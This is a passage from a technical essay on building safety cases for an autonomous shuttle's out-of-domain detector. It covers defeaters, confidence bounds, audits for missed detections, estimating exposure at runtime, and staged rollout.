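Engineers can record these doubts in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the British defence laboratory use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as footage of the shuttle's detector repeatedly accepting unmapped roadworks. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all the fog samples came from one morning.

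One of Bloomfield and colleagues' patterns resembles the doubt formula. It starts with a claim and a level of confidence in it, which may come from statistics. Assessors list the defeaters, judge how much extra doubt they create, and combine that doubt with the original confidence to get a new one. A separate side claim must justify the method of combining them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic. In many cases, they expect assessors to deal with the defeaters until none seems significant, then keep the original confidence and call it "adequate".

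How much doubt this removes depends on what the assessors do about each defeater. Three from the shuttle's case might go like this:

| Defeater | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test contains no roadworks | The testers collect some and measure the miss rate | Less doubt, and probably a worse miss rate |
| Frames from one drive resemble each other | A statistician counts drives instead of frames | Less doubt, and a higher bound |
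| The snow footage comes from another town | A panel judges the difference insignificant | The same evidence as before |

New data or a corrected calculation answers the first two. In the third case, the panel may know a lot about snow and its judgment may be sound, but the safety case has only made the doubt explicit. If the panel sets the doubt about the assumption to zero, the bound in the earlier example drops from 10.1% to 5.1%, even though no new pictures have been tested.

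Recording doubts is still useful, because a regulator can challenge the panel's reasoning about snow only if it is written down. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, calls for actively searching for defeaters to counter confirmation bias. A finished case also records the defeaters that have been addressed.

Bloomfield and Rushby would object to reducing all this to one *x*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises their position that no single measurement can capture confidence. They look separately at the support for a case, the arguments against it and the doubts that remain. Their objection is reasonable, because the 5% in the shuttle example is a guess, and multiplying guesses together can make them seem more reliable than they are.

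The operator can avoid much of the guessing by calculating how large the doubt can be before the claim fails. If undetected outside states may take up 0.01% of running time, the miss rate can be as high as 20% at the shuttle's exposure. With *b* = 0.001, the formula then gives a limit of 19.9% on the total doubt. A panel might well agree that the doubt is below this limit without agreeing on an exact figure. If undetected outside states may take up only 0.001% of running time, the total doubt must stay below 1.9%. A test at 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt, so it is too weak even if everyone accepts the assumptions.

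Some doubts remain however careful the argument is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper about safety arguments for advanced AI models, adds "contextual doubt" to Bloomfield and Rushby's categories. This category covers outside factors that developers can't control and assumptions about where the system will operate, such as the mix of fog, snow, darkness and roadworks assumed for the shuttle. According to the paper, monitoring the safety case during operation is one way to manage such doubts.

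### Looking for misses in service

Monitoring is harder than it sounds because a miss raises no alarm. When the detector accepts unmapped roadworks, the shuttle drives on and the log shows an ordinary minute. Somebody therefore has to audit the inputs that the detector accepted. With an exposure of 0.05%, a miss rate of 10.3% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of accepted inputs that are misses is

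*qm* / [*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)] ≈ 0.0052%

or about 1 in 19,000. An auditor who picked accepted frames at random and spent ten seconds on each would work for about 53 hours, on average, for every miss she found.

The advantage of a random audit is that it estimates *qm*, the term in the risk formula, directly. The auditor multiplies the share of audited inputs that are misses by the share of all inputs that the detector accepts, and doesn't have to know the exposure, the miss rate or the list of kinds.

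The drawback is the number of samples required. After 5,990 independent frames without a miss, one can say with 95% confidence that misses make up less than 0.05% of accepted inputs, which the operator already knew from the exposure. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 29,956 such frames, and at the shuttle's true miss rate there is a 79% chance that at least one of them would be a miss. Frames from the same roadworks also aren't independent, and the shuttle leaves its domain only about nine times a year.

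If an auditor mistakes one in every 1,000 ordinary frames for an outside state, she will report about 19 false misses for every real one. The operator would need to check each report with a second person or against a source such as the weather station.

A targeted audit uses those other sources, such as visibility readings, sunset times and roadworks permits, to find the minutes when the shuttle was probably outside its domain, then checks what the detector did. The detector misses about one in ten of the minutes outside the domain, so this search finds roughly 2,000 times as many misses per minute checked as a random one. It also gives a miss rate for each kind of outside condition, which the operator can compare with the test results. However, it can't identify the minutes when there was smoke if nobody keeps a record of fires.

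The operator should do both, but shouldn't expect much from the random audit at first. Suppose auditors use the records to find every exit of a listed kind, then check 3,000 random minutes from the rest of the year and find no outside states. At 95% confidence, unlisted outside states could still take up as much as 0.1% of the remaining time, or 180 minutes a year, twice the shuttle's known exposure. Random checks would take years to rule out rare unlisted states, but they can reveal a kind that nobody has thought of.

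Another way to choose inputs for review is to run a second detector with a different design and pick the ones on which the two disagree. This could find many misses quickly, but it can't show that few remain, because both detectors may miss the same cases.

An accident-free record provides very little evidence about the detector's miss rate, so it can't replace an audit. The shuttle spends only nine minutes a year in outside states that the detector has missed, and most of those minutes will probably pass without an accident.

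The number of alarms can also be misleading. If the shuttle stops less often this year than last, it may have spent less time outside its domain, or the detector may have missed more out-of-domain states. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* likewise concludes that extrapolating the trend in human drivers' takeovers is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

### When exposure changes

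A change in exposure usually affects both *q* and *m*, because the extra outside time rarely has the same mix of conditions as before. Suppose the town replaces its sewers, and the shuttle's time among unmapped roadworks rises from 13.5 to 135 minutes a year. Its total outside time slightly more than doubles, from 90 minutes to about 212. But the detector misses 60% of the added time, so its overall miss rate rises from 10.3% to 39%, and undetected outside time increases almost ninefold, from 9 minutes to 82.

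A safety claim therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a condition under which it lapses. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues model exposure as rising over time, because sign designs, buildings and road users change. They would estimate it from records of where a fleet has driven, the images it has recorded and how often signs have changed. The resulting curve shows when the claim will fail. If tests had bounded the failure rate inside the domain at 0.1%, and the car had no detectors, the 0.2% target would hold until exposure reached about 0.1%.

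Operators would naturally like to read current exposure off the detector itself. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, do this for OOD inputs, with a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the detector raises an alarm on a share *t* of inputs, then

*t* = (1 − *m*)*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)

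and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*t* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The tests of the method used five image collections, including wildlife camera photographs and images of colon polyps, and varied how often unfamiliar images appeared. When a detector's average accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images was above roughly 75%, the estimated frequency of unfamiliar images was typically within 10 percentage points of the true frequency.

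That accuracy is enough to notice that a hospital has bought a different camera, but the shuttle's exposure is 0.05%, 200 times smaller than such an error. Nearly all the shuttle's alarms are false, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate greatly distorts the estimate. If the operator believes the rate is 1% when it is really 1.05%, the estimated exposure is 0.11%, more than double the true value. If the real rate is 0.95%, the estimate is negative.

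The method also requires a miss rate, which it assumes is constant. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become less accurate when the detector catches some kinds of unfamiliar data more often than others. During the sewer works, the detector would catch only 40% of the extra time outside the domain. Even with the correct false-alarm rate, the estimate of total exposure would be about 140 minutes instead of 212. The error would be largest when the shuttle was encountering more of the conditions its detector misses.

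The operator is better off counting minutes outside the domain from weather, sunset and permit records. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. Crossing it is a sign that part of a safety case may no longer hold. One of their examples is how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. The shuttle's operator could set an indicator for each kind of state outside the domain, and review the claim if unmapped roadworks exceeded, say, three minutes in a month. A single indicator for total exposure would count an extra hour of fog the same as an extra hour of roadworks, although the detector misses about seven seconds of the fog and 36 minutes of the roadworks.

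Expansion also changes exposure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose rolling out a new type of system in stages, using safe operation at each stage as evidence for a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a system needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but only 10⁵ hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough to start. They accept that early users face a higher risk than later ones, though still an acceptably low one.

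The shuttle's operator could begin with one vehicle, audit it for a year and then add more on the same streets. This reasoning depends on the future resembling the past, so it doesn't automatically apply to another town. That town might have less fog and twice as many roadworks, so the operator would have to recalculate both the exposure and the miss rate from its records.
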